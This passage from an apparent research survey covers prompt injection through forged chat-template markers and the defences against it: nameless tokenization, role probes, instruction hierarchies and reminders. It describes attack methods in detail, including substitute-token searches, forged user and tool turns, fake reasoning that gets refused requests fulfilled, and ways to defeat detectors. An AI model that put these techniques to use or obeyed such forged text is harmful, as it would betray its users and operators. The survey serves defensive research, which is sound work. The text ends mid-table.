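A model uses each token's number to look up a vector, a list of values learned in training, and computes with that vector. Zhan and colleagues replaced only the vectors at the forged markers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time with the genuine vectors, 96.1% with the vector of a different reserved token, and 98.4% with the closest vector belonging to an ordinary token. With the average of the split marker's vectors, it succeeded only 58.4% of the time. So on this model an ordinary token can substitute for a reserved one if its vector is close enough. On Qwen3-8B, however, the closest ordinary vector worked no better than the split marker.

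Chat training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to create this sensitivity. The researchers compared three chat-trained models with their base versions. All three trained models favoured the reserved marker over the split one, but none of the base versions did.

The Llama result gives an attacker an obvious opening, because splitting reserved tokens does nothing to an ordinary token with a similar vector. Zhan and colleagues tested this by trying 115 to 133 spellings of the markers on each model, none of which produced a reserved token. They picked the best spelling on one set of cases and measured it on another. These are the attacker's best success rates on direct harm:

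| Model | No defence | Markers split, six fixed respellings | Markers split, spelling found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

Splitting reduced the attacker's success by 10.8 to 51.8 points against the six respellings, but by only 1.6 to 12.2 points against the search. On Qwen3-8B, the most successful spelling left out a closing character. On the other three models, it replaced each marker with an ordinary token that had a similar vector. Such a token need not look like a marker, so a filter that searches for marker-like strings could easily miss it.

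The search takes some work, because the attacker needs the model's vectors, which anyone can download for an open model, and a machine to run the trials on. Splitting the markers stops attackers who only copy the published template, and they may well be the majority. But once someone finds a substitute for the markers that works well on a popular model, others can copy that too.

### The special-token flag and tool markers

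The usual way to split the markers is to turn on split_special_tokens, which is off by default according to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Tokenizers*. The option splits only tokens that the model's developer has declared special. If a developer puts a token in the added-token table without declaring it special, the tokenizer keeps it whole even with the option on. Many developers add the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning this way.

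Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, measured how common the problem is. They started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and kept the 256 that had a chat template, used at least one control token and had a tokenizer that loaded without running the repository's own code. They then tried to get a reserved token into each prompt using only the text of a user message. They succeeded on all 256 with default settings and on 56.6% with the option on. The results with the option on varied widely by developer. 84.7% of the 59 Qwen tokenizers and 72.2% of the 18 from DeepSeek remained forgeable, while the option protected all 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

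Zhan and colleagues counted differently and got a similar result. They sorted 400 popular chat models into 67 groups whose tokenizers behave identically. In 33 groups, covering 255 models, the option left at least one tool or reasoning marker whole. Both teams started from the most downloaded models, so their samples probably overlap a lot.

Forged tool markers matter for agents because web pages and emails reach them as tool results. In the support assistant, a letter could close the result that contains it and open a second one that looks like another lookup in the case file. Zhan and colleagues built a block of this kind entirely from markers that the option misses, and found identity gaps of 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models that have such markers. On the same models, the fake tool result was 18 to 51 points weaker as an attack than the forged system message. The option therefore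 blocks the more dangerous forgery on these models, but a developer who turns it on may wrongly assume it blocks both.

The option skips the undeclared markers without raising an error or otherwise warning the developer. Zhan and colleagues found that trying to fix this by calling the subword model directly, which bypasses the table, drops leading spaces, loses some accents and deletes emoji. These faults don't appear with a plain-English marker, which is what most people would use as a test.

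### Nameless tokenization

Yang and colleagues propose a way to split the markers that does not depend on how a developer declared them. They call a token nameless if it has a number and a vector but the tokenizer never produces it from any string of characters. If control tokens are nameless, message text cannot produce them, so another part of the software has to insert the genuine ones.

The first component is a content encoder, which handles text. To make it, the software saves a copy of the model's tokenizer, empties its table of added tokens, removes the step that inserts markers at the start or end of a text, and loads the result. The copy splits ordinary text into the same tokens as the original. It also splits the characters of a role marker like any other text, because its table has no entry to match them.

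The second component is a template layer, which writes the markers. It works as follows:

1. The software renders the chat template with a placeholder in place of each message. The result contains no outsider's text, so every marker in it comes from the template.
2. The software cuts the result at those markers and writes the reserved number for each one directly into the token sequence.
3. It puts the messages back where the placeholders were and passes each stretch of text between two markers to the content encoder.

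Some of these stretches contain a little template text, such as a role name or a line break, as well as the message. A tokenizer may merge characters across the join between the two, so encoding them separately could give the model slightly different tokens from those it was trained on.

The second step turns the company's real markers into reserved tokens. If the customer's letter contains a forged system marker, the third step passes it through the content encoder, so the model can still read it, but as ordinary characters.

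The guarantee is easy to write down. Let *C* be the set of reserved numbers that the template uses, let *t* be any text that an outsider supplies, and let *E*(*t*) be the set of numbers that the content encoder produces from it. Then

*E*(*t*) ∩ *C* = ∅

for every *t*, so no text can produce a control token. This needs no list of forbidden strings and no guess about what the attacker will try. Yang and colleagues did run a test, using 16,415 altered versions of the markers with changes of case, invisible characters and unusual Unicode forms. With standard tokenization, 27.3% of them put a reserved token into the prompt, and with the special-token option on, 5.1% did. With nameless tokenization none did.

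Zhan and colleagues built a similar encoder and found that emptying the table isn't enough for Kimi-K2, a model from Moonshot AI. Its ordinary vocabulary includes the numbers of five tool markers, so the subword model can still produce them. The encoder then has to exclude those five numbers and split the text another way, which is always possible because the vocabulary has a token for every byte. A developer who adopts the method should first check where the model stores its control tokens.

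### Filtering the text instead

An application can also deal with forged markers by changing the text before it reaches the tokenizer. Stripping deletes the marker strings, masking replaces them with a placeholder, and escaping swaps their characters for similar-looking ones. All three blocked every altered marker in the test above, but they reduce accuracy on text that legitimately contains markers, such as a programmer's log of a chat session or a guide to chat templates.

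Yang and colleagues measured this with 200 questions about blocks of text containing the model's own markers. The model had to copy the block, name the first marker, count the markers, or rewrite the block with the markers blacked out. These are the shares of correct answers, averaged over five models:

| Treatment of the text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Standard tokenization | 8.5% |
| Stripping | 2.2% |
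| Masking | 23.0% |
| Escaping | 24.1% |
| Nameless tokenization | 59.9% |

Standard tokenization does so badly partly because a model that tries to copy an end-of-message marker produces the real token, which ends its reply. With nameless tokenization the marker is just text, and the model can usually copy it. The questions are artificial, so they show how much filtering damages such text but not how often a business would receive it. A payments company would presumably receive it rarely.

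On attack-free versions of three standard language tasks, nameless tokenization produced the same tokens as the standard method in every prompt. Average accuracy was 88.9% with nameless tokenization and 89.1% with the standard method, and the whole difference came from one model whose output varies slightly from run to run. Switching tokenizers therefore does not seem to reduce accuracy in ordinary applications.

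### Attack rates with a bare task instruction

Closing the channel stopped far fewer attacks than the identity gap would suggest. Yang and colleagues tested five open models on 296 items, each asking the model to judge the sentiment of a text, decide whether one sentence implies another, or answer a question about a passage. The system message stated only the task. At the end of the user's message, the attacker added an instruction to print a certain string. Only the marker in front of this instruction varied.

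The plain attack had no marker, and the look-alike attack used misspelled ones. The forged turn closed the user's message, added a short fake reply from the assistant and opened a new user message. The forged system and forged tool attacks put the instruction into a message of that kind instead. The table shows average success rates:

| Attack | Standard | Nameless | Stripping | Masking | Escaping |
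|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 62.5% | 62.4% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.3% |
| Forged turn | 99.9% | 92.8% | 74.6% | 77.8% | 94.7% |
| Forged system | 46.9% | 68.0% | 64.5% | 61.8% | 59.7% |
| Forged tool (two models) | 33.1% | 7.4% | 34.0% | 64.4% | 23.8% |
| Look-alike marker | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |

For the forged turn, text that looked like a message boundary added 30.4 points over the plain instruction, and the reserved tokens added only another 7.1. Nearly all of that further gain came from Ministral-3-8B, where success rose from 67.2% to 100%. The reserved tokens added two points or less on each of the other four models. When the researchers reworded the injected instruction as a request for a verification code, the reserved tokens added nothing on average.

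Nameless tokenization raised the average success rate of the forged system attack from 46.9% to 68.0%. The largest increase was on Llama-3.1-8B, from 25.7% to 90.9%, while success on Qwen3.8-27B fell from 100% to 71.3%. Reserved tokens place the forged instruction in a separate system message, followed by the start of a new, empty user message. Yang and colleagues point out that removing those tokens leaves the forged text inside the user message that the model is answering. The instruction then comes near the end of that message, where several of these models follow almost any instruction. Stripping, masking and escaping also raised the average success rate.

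By contrast, the success rate of the forged tool result fell from 33.1% to 7.4%. Only two of the five models have a tool role, and the attack hardly ever worked on one of them, Ministral-3-8B, so the drop comes almost entirely from the other, Qwen3.8-27B.

### Attack rates with a defensive sentence

Yang and colleagues then repeated the attacks with one defensive sentence added to the system message, which told the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it. This is an ordinary prompt-level control, and its effect varied enormously from model to model:

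| Model | Plain instruction | Forged turn, standard | Forged turn, nameless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 99.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2% | 45.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

On Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B, the sentence stopped nearly all plain instructions but did not stop forged turns. Removing the reserved tokens cut the success rate of forged turns on Llama-3.1-8B from 98.3% to 50.0%. On GPT-OSS-20B, neither the sentence nor the tokenizer change helped, while on Gemma-4-31B the sentence alone provided almost all the protection. The success rate of forged tool results on Qwen3.8-27B fell from 53.4% to 0.7%.

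The 50.0% that remains on Llama-3.1-8B is close to the 54.1% that misspelled markers achieved there, as expected, since both kinds of marker are now ordinary text that looks like a message boundary. Filtering did better on this measure. Masking brought the forged turn down to 23.6% on Llama-3.1-8B, and stripping brought it to 0.7% on Ministral-3-8B, where nameless tokenization left 23.3%. An application whose users never need to discuss chat templates might reasonably filter the text as well.

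These results also help to explain why the two studies seem to disagree about Llama-3.1-8B. Zhan and colleagues found that reserved tokens made a difference of 58.2 points in the direct-harm cases, while Yang and colleagues found a difference of 0.3 points for a forged turn with the bare task instruction. With the defensive sentence, the second figure rises to 48.3 points, roughly in line with the first.

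The most likely reason is that a forged boundary helps only if the model would otherwise give the text less weight. In the bare set-up, the attacker writes in the user's own message, and nothing tells the model to disregard that text. A plain instruction already succeeded 63.2% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, and adding a boundary made of ordinary text raised that to 99.7%, which left almost no room for reserved tokens to improve the result. Deng and colleagues' measurement had the same ceiling effect. In InjecAgent, by contrast, the instruction arrives in a tool result, which chat models are usually trained to give less weight than a user's message, and it has to make the agent call a tool unrelated to the task.

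That account does not explain everything. The two studies' forged system messages have much the same structure, yet removing reserved tokens made the attack far weaker on Llama-3.1-8B in InjecAgent and far stronger in Yang and colleagues' tests. The studies differ in the position of the text, the attacker's goal and the rest of the prompt, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time. Zhan and colleagues' set-up is closer to that of agents that read web pages and emails, so their larger estimates are probably the better guide for those agents, at least against attackers who do not search for substitute tokens.

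Training can also change how well a model resists these attacks. Yang and colleagues tested a model trained with ASIDE, a method that represents instructions and data differently inside the model. It resisted nearly every attack with either tokenizer, but its accuracy on the ordinary tasks was 74.7%, compared with 86.1% for a similar model without ASIDE. Instructional segment embeddings, a related method, lowered accuracy by only about one point. With that method, nameless tokenization cut the success rate of the forged turn attack from 26.0% to 2.0% but raised that of the forged system attack from 20.6% to 63.2%.

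### Exactly what the tokenizer guarantees

Nameless tokenization guarantees that no text in a message can become one of the template's control tokens, and that every character still reaches the model. A developer can therefore be sure that each reserved role marker in the prompt came from the template. This guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes and however the developers trained the model, and few other defences can offer a similar one.

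The guarantee applies only to text that passes through the renderer. If a service lets callers send token numbers instead of text, they can send the reserved ones. Software that rebuilds prompts elsewhere, for example from logs, needs the same protection. An intermediary that can edit the original list of messages doesn't need to forge a marker, because it can add a system message and the template will supply a genuine marker.

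The guarantee also does not cover what the model does with the text. The model can still follow a plain instruction, or treat a misspelled marker or an ordinary token with a similar vector as a real marker, and it may infer who is speaking partly from writing style. The look-alike line in the customer's letter contains no role marker, so nameless tokenization passes it to the model unchanged.

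## How models judge who is speaking

If the payments company's software splits every forged marker into ordinary tokens, the only reserved role markers in the prompt are those the chat template inserted. A model could then tell who sent any passage by looking back to the last reserved marker and reading the role beside it. But forged messages made of ordinary text still often succeed, so models must also rely on other clues.

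### A rule that would be enough

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, show that a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, could follow this rule with only two layers. In their version, each message opens with a reserved start token, then a role word such as "user" or "tool", then the content. The first layer looks at the token just before each position and records whether it was a real start token or a forged one made of ordinary text. The second layer gives every earlier position *j* a score:

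*score*(*j*) = κ*j* + β(*role*<sub>*j*</sub> + *real*<sub>*j*</sub> + η · *fake*<sub>*j*</sub>)

Here *role* is 1 if the token at *j* is a role word, *real* is 1 if a real start comes just before it, and *fake* is 1 if a forged start does. Each is 0 otherwise. The constant β is large, so a role word after a start outscores everything else, and the κ term picks the most recent such word. The network then takes the sender from that word.

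The rule's safety depends on η, which sets how much a forged start counts. If η is 0, the network identifies the right sender whatever the attacker writes. If η is 1, it takes the sender from the latest role word after any start, real or forged. Edelman and colleagues prove both results for every conversation up to a fixed length.

In a conversation without forged markers, *fake* is always 0, so η makes no difference to the output. Training on such conversations therefore gives the network no reason to prefer the safe value. With other weights, the same network can ignore structure and guess from the words, by giving each token *x* the value

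log [*P*(*x* | user) / *P*(*x* | tool)]

and averaging the values near the end of the message. That guess is also usually right in ordinary use, since short requests tend to come from users and blocks of JSON from tools. The rules differ only under attack:

| Rule | Ordinary conversation | User-like words in a tool result | Forged boundary, neutral words | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by the words | Right | Fooled | Right | Fooled |
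| Trust any start, real or forged | Right | Right | Fooled | Fooled |
| Trust real starts only | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The proof shows that a network could use the last rule. It does not show which rule training will find.

### Reading roles inside the model

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking mostly by style. They use "role confusion" to describe a model treating text as if it came from a particular role when it only resembles text from that role. For example, the support assistant could give a sentence in the customer's letter a staff member's authority because it reads like a staff member's request, even though it arrived in a tool result.

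They tested this with linear probes. For every token, each layer of a model produces a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each possible role and turns the sums into probabilities. For a hidden state *h* and a role *r*,

*P*(*r* | *h*) ∝ exp(*w*<sub>*r*</sub> · *h* + *b*<sub>*r*</sub>)

where the weights *w* and *b* come from labelled examples. The model itself stays unchanged.

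To train the probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text for each model and made a copy of every passage in each role's markers. The words were the same in every copy, so the probe could learn only the differences that the markers caused. Real conversations would make poor training examples because user messages differ from tool results in style as well as in their markers.

The researchers then ran the probe on a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. With the correct markers, the probe scored the model's reasoning as 85% reasoning. With all markers removed, the score was 83%. When they put the entire conversation inside one user message, the probe still scored the reasoning as 85% reasoning and only 2% user text.

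The pattern held on four models and 200 conversations, in which the researchers moved text written by users into tool results:

| Model | Scored as user text, in user markers | Scored as user text, in tool markers | Scored as tool text, in tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

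If the markers decided the matter, the middle column would be close to zero.

The scores also correlate with behaviour. Ye and colleagues added a passage to harmful requests that imitated the target model's private reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. Success averaged 60% across six OpenAI models that had almost never complied with the plain requests. Absurd justifications, such as the user wearing a green shirt, did nearly as well as plausible ones. But when another model rewrote the passages in ordinary prose while keeping the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%, and the passages' average score as reasoning fell from 79% to 29%. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing just the words "The user" lowered success from 61% to 42%, a drop that is hard to explain by the strength of the argument.

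To test attacks through tool results, the researchers placed one fixed command to send out a secret file inside 212 wrappers and made 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b. The command succeeded 2% of the time where it scored lowest as user text and 70% where it scored highest. The score still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role each wrapper claimed. A plain sentence attributing the text to the user was often enough to raise the score. Wrappers that named the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% of the ranking.

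### Structure counts too

Ye and colleagues conclude that style overrides the markers. Edelman and colleagues agree that style misleads models, but find that structure does too, and that the relative effect of each varies by model.

In their "Who Said What" test, the researchers gave a model a finished conversation, quoted a few words from it and asked whether the message containing them was a tool result. To test the effect of content alone, they merged several real messages into one, so that a passage in the middle read like a message from a different role but had no boundary around it. To test the effect of structure alone, they filled the messages with random web text, which gives no hint of the sender, and put imitation markers made of ordinary text around a passage.

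Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever fooled by misleading content but did badly on forged structure. GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by content. The results changed with the wording of the question, and Edelman and colleagues do not claim that any model relies on content and structure in fixed proportions. The results therefore support the conclusion that both cues matter more strongly than they support a ranking of the models.

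Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments tested style against different cues. In the tomato conversation, Ye and colleagues removed all the inner markers, so the style of the reasoning competed only with one pair of markers around the whole conversation. They did not test neutral text inside a convincing forged boundary. Their wrappers for the secret-file command included imitation chat headers, and some of these scored very high as user text.

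Genuine boundaries also affect behaviour more than the probe results suggest. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models pairs of conflicting instructions and varied only how they were delivered. When both instructions were in one message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either instruction followed the first. When each instruction had its own message, only 23% to 63% did. A model that ignored markers would not change its choice so much.

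The two studies nearly contradict each other on gpt-oss. Ye and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b's hidden states resemble system text mainly near the start of the prompt. Their probe scored a genuine system message placed 100 tokens in at only 5% as system text, but scored unmarked text at the very start at close to 100%. Yet when Laddha and colleagues sent an operator's policy last, as a real developer message, both gpt-oss models followed it in about 88% of conflicts, against 54% to 63% when the same text was sent with a label in a user message. Both findings could be right, because gpt-oss separates the developer and system roles and the studies used different prompts. But the models evidently responded to a role marker that a probe might have missed.

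Accurate probes can also find directions that have little influence on what the model does. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system message in only 10% of its conflicts with the user. A linear probe predicted which side would win with 97% balanced accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the type of conflict and the wording style. The researchers then pushed the model's hidden states along various probe directions. On four kinds of conflict, the direction that best separated the outcomes raised system compliance only from 13.2% to 15.6%, while an average of four other probe directions raised it to 53.0%. Ye and colleagues have strong evidence that style matters, because changing the style changed the outcome. Their claim that the markers barely register inside the model is less secure because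 it relies more on probes.

### Impersonating the user to frontier models

An attack that forges both content and structure exploits both weaknesses. Edelman and colleagues wrote text for a tool result that imitates the end of that result, the assistant's reply, and a new user message asking for the attacker's task. The text then imitates another tool call and the start of its result, so that the real marker at the end closes the forged result. The tokenizer split all the fake markers into ordinary tokens.

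They ran the attack on more than a hundred random pairs of tasks per model from AgentDojo's office workspace. Some of the attackers' tasks are plainly malicious, and a model may refuse them whoever asks. The researchers therefore also had the real user make each request, after the original task was finished, and compared the two rates:

| Model | Injected rate as a share of the user's | Followed when injected | Followed when the user asked |
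|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

On four of the six models, the forged user had nearly the same authority as the real one. The value above 100% for Claude Opus 5 is within the margin of error. The share measures impersonation, not overall danger, and Claude Opus 5 declined most of these requests whether they came from the real user or the forged one.

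The researchers also built a simpler testbed of 24 short tasks involving bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and heating controls. Any task could be assigned to the user or the attacker, so a model rarely had reason to object to the task itself. The attack succeeded every time on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, 98.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5, and 98.5% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. It succeeded less often on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 72.5%, but the AgentDojo figures show that this model doesn't resist the attack in every setting.

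These rates are well above most of those Zhan and colleagues measured with split markers. Edelman and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the attacker constructs the forgery. The tasks must also account for some of it, since InjecAgent's attacks are meant to directly harm the user or steal data, while only about a third of the attacks in this testbed involved a security-sensitive task.

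Edelman and colleagues also made the attack easier by leaving text in the tool result unescaped. AgentDojo normally writes tool results in YAML, a text format for structured data, which escapes some characters. With that default, the attack still reached 86.6% of the real user's rate on GPT-5.4, but the researchers could not make it work on Claude Opus 5. When they used JSON with quotation marks and line breaks escaped, it reached 82.6% on GPT-5.4 and 83.6% on Claude Opus 5. Escaping therefore seems to help for some combinations of model and format, and developers would have to test their own.

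### Training against the wrong cue

Developers already train models to ignore instructions in tool results, yet forged user messages still often succeed. To investigate why, Edelman and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on artificial conversations in which each role had its own typical mix of words. The network had to reply differently to users and tools.

The network's training had three stages, loosely modelled on a real model's. In the first stage, 90% of the conversations had no boundaries, and the rest had boundaries written in ordinary tokens. The second stage used reserved markers. The third added attacks in which a message contained words typical of the wrong role, and taught the network to reply according to the true role.

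After the second stage, the network handled clean conversations and forged boundaries well but made errors when the text contained misleading words. The third stage made it resistant to misleading words, but it now made errors on forged boundaries. The full attack, which combined the two, remained effective throughout. The network's attention had moved from nearby content to the latest role word at the start of a message, whether the marker before that word was real or forged. The first stage had rewarded this behaviour, and the last two did not penalise it because they contained no forged markers.

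The researchers then checked a real model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the "Who Said What" questions. They fine-tuned one copy against misleading content and another against forged markers, and tested both on attacks that they had left out of training. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
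| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forgery of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other forged markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy learned to resist the kind of attack it was trained on perfectly, but gained almost no resistance to the other kind. This makes it plausible that training against ordinary injections leaves frontier models open to forged structure, though outsiders cannot see what those models trained on. An obvious remedy is to train on both kinds of attack. Edelman and colleagues report no copy trained that way. They expect such training to help, but warn that other forgeries may still work.

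### Comparing the inferred role with the known one

The server builds the prompt, so it knows the true role of every token. If it could also read the role the model has inferred for each token, any mismatch would be a warning. Ye and colleagues raised this as an open question, and Edelman and colleagues built a detector based on the idea.

The first defence tried was to ask the model whether a quoted span came from a tool. This detected 100% of successful injections until the attacker added a line telling the model to attribute everything to a tool. Detection then fell to zero on Gemma 4 31B and to 25.0% on Qwen3.5-27B. The extra questions also required a lot of computation.

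Their second method uses a linear probe to classify each token as tool output or not. They trained it on fake conversations with genuine role markers and random tokens for content, so the training data contained no injections. Unlike Ye and colleagues' probes, this one was trained on whole conversations. The detector uses the hidden states of every layer and scores a tool result by its most suspicious token, so an attacker can't hide a forged request by surrounding it with harmless text.

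On both models, the detector could catch more than 99% of successful attacks without flagging any of the 2,156 clean runs. Probes trained directly on examples of injections did worse, as did the best of more than a hundred probes built on Ye and colleagues' method. In a separate comparison, the researchers set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The detector flagged none of 1,000 clean conversations, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.4%. It also caught every attack that included the line written to defeat the questions.

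Edelman and colleagues report no attack optimised against the probe, so nobody yet knows how it performs against an adaptive attacker. On an open model, such an attacker could train a similar probe and search for wording that the model obeys but the probe scores as tool output. If the probe reads the same signal that the model acts on, wording that evades the probe should also be less effective on the model, but the steering results on Llama-3.1-8B are a reason not to rely on this.

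The detector also covers only impersonation, so it would miss a customer's open request for an exemption. The researchers trained the probe to separate tool text from user and assistant text, so its accuracy on text that imitates a system message is unknown. If the application pastes the letter into the staff member's own message, the letter's known role is "user", so a forged staff request creates no mismatch.

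A broader test gave much weaker results. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five detectors that read a model's internal state, using 2,000 varied injections per model. They placed the outside text in the user's message, so their version of the role probe measured how closely that text resembled system text. The probe's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random attack above a random harmless input, so guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.707 on a Qwen model and 0.770 on a Gemma model, or 0.822 and 0.802 on successful attacks alone. A detector that tracks attention shifting away from the user's instruction did better on successful attacks, at 0.949 and 0.887. The attackers never saw the detectors' scores in this test either.

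These figures come from a different probe and different attacks, so they do not refute the near-perfect ones, but they do suggest that a role detector should not be used alone. Running one requires access to the model's hidden states, so a company that uses a model through an ordinary API cannot do it. Model providers can, and Edelman and colleagues note that Anthropic already uses linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

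### Marking the role of every token

A role marker appears once, at the start of a message, and the model has to carry the information forward. Some researchers would rather change the architecture so that every token carries its role. With role embeddings, the software adds a vector for the sender's role to each token's own vector:

*input* = *vector of the token* + *vector of its role*

The server chooses the role vector, so nothing the customer types can change it. Each token of the letter's look-alike line would enter the model with the vector for tool output. A related design leaves gaps in the position numbers between messages, which makes the boundaries easier to find. Another feeds each role's text to the model as a separate stream, so the customer's letter and the staff member's request never share a sequence.

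All three designs make the true role harder to lose, but the model must still learn to use it instead of judging the role by the words. Edelman and colleagues report that the studies proposing these designs found better resistance to prompt injection but did not test forged special tokens.

Yang and colleagues tested forged markers on two models of this general kind when they evaluated nameless tokenization. In the one with instructional segment embeddings, a form of role embedding, splitting the markers stopped nearly all forged turns from working but made forged system messages succeed more often. The other, ASIDE, resisted nearly all the forgeries but was less accurate on ordinary tasks.

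## Instructions that override per-turn safety rules

Even if the support assistant recognises that the customer wrote the letter, it still has to decide whether anything in the letter can change the company's rule on account numbers. The customer can use a meta-instruction to target that decision without impersonating anyone.

At OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, set out the intended order of precedence as a short procedure. System messages, which OpenAI reserves for the model's provider, rank highest. Below them come messages from the developer who builds the application, then user messages, then tool results. Let *B*<sub>0</sub> be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*<sub>*i*</sub> be the responses that the instructions from the *i*-th source allow. Working down the ranking,

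*B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>*i*</sub>, if that leaves at least one response

*B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, otherwise

A lower-ranked source can further restrict the allowed responses but cannot add to them. If the company has ruled out every reply that contains the other party's account number, a letter cannot permit one. If two instructions of equal rank conflict, the later one takes precedence.

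### Four ways to override a rule

The procedure takes for granted what each rule means, who issued it and when. A customer who wants the account number can try to change the model's view of any of these:

| Form | Claim in the customer's letter | Evidence that would justify accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the rule | The rule on account numbers no longer applies to this case | A withdrawal by the company, sent through a channel that customers cannot write to |
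| Redefining its words | In this dispute, "account number" does not include the number in question | A definition in the company's own policy |
| Claiming an exemption | The company has already approved disclosure to this customer | An approval in the company's records that covers this customer and this number |
| Claiming a newer rule | The company has replaced the rule with one that allows disclosure | The new rule itself, from whoever issued the old one, with a date or version number |

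*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which proposes a minimal security standard for models, similarly lists what user messages should not be able to do: disable safety behaviour, redefine the model's role, suppress refusals or authorise restricted content.

Cancellation is the easiest form to reject. The model only needs to know that the text comes from a customer, because a customer cannot permit what the company forbids.

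The claim that the letter's rule is newer exploits the tie-break, which favours later instructions. The claim is plausible because companies do replace their rules, but the tie-break applies only between sources of equal rank, so the letter's date should not matter. The application removes this protection if it pastes its own line and the letter into one user message, which gives them the same rank. If the letter comes second, the model has a reason to prefer it. The company can prevent this by sending its line as a separate developer or system message.

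Redefinition and exemption are harder to handle because they leave the rule in force and change only what it seems to cover. The assistant can't ignore all the facts in a customer's letter, since staff need them to reply. It therefore has to check any claim about what the rule covers against something the customer could not have written. If it has no access to the company's approvals, it should leave the number out and tell the staff member that the letter claims an exemption. The same applies when the staff member claims one, because staff have more authority than customers but still can't override the company's rule.

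### Why applications repeat the rule

Applications repeat rules mainly because models tend to follow an instruction less closely as more conversation follows it. A per-turn instruction repeats the rule near the end of the prompt, next to the text the model is about to answer. If the application adds it after the untrusted material, the company's instruction also comes last.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far models drift and how much reminders help. At each turn *t*, they compared the test model's probabilities for its next words, *q*<sub>*t*</sub>, with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, given the same conversation, *p*<sub>*t*</sub>. Their measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

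*D*<sub>*t*</sub> = *KL*(*q*<sub>*t*</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>*t*</sub>)

One experiment used τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline conversations. The test models played customers with fixed goals, such as exchanging a keyboard, and the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. Average divergence fell by 7.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, 6.5% on Qwen2-7B and 11.8% on Llama-3.1-70B. A judge model rated how well the replies fitted the goal, and its ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4.

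In a second experiment, the models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules on length, tone and format, while the user made requests that increasingly conflicted with those rules. Divergence moved up and down but did not keep growing. Dongre and colleagues explain this as a pull towards a stable level. To estimate that level, they fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

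*D*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *D*<sub>*t*</sub> = *a* + *bD*<sub>*t*</sub>

The stable level is then −*a*/*b*. A negative *b* means that high values tend to fall and low ones to rise. Every fitted *b* was negative, but several were close to −1, which random variation around a constant average would also produce. The results are therefore better evidence that drift levels off over a short conversation than that anything pulls it back. The reminders also did not always lower the estimated level. It fell from 20.4 to 17.6 on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 on Llama-3.1-70B, although the researchers describe the downward shift as consistent.

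None of these conversations had an attacker or a safety rule. They support repeating a rule that the model might otherwise neglect, but resisting a letter's instruction to set the rule aside is a different problem.

### A reminder added to recorded attacks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, tested a reminder against actual injections. They collected 111 runs in AgentDojo in which one of three Qwen3 models had carried out the attacker's instruction. They rebuilt the prompt as it stood just before the harmful action, added a one-line defensive reminder as a user message, and let the model continue. The reminder succeeded if the attacker's action disappeared and the model still pursued the user's task:

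| Model | Runs redirected |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 52% |
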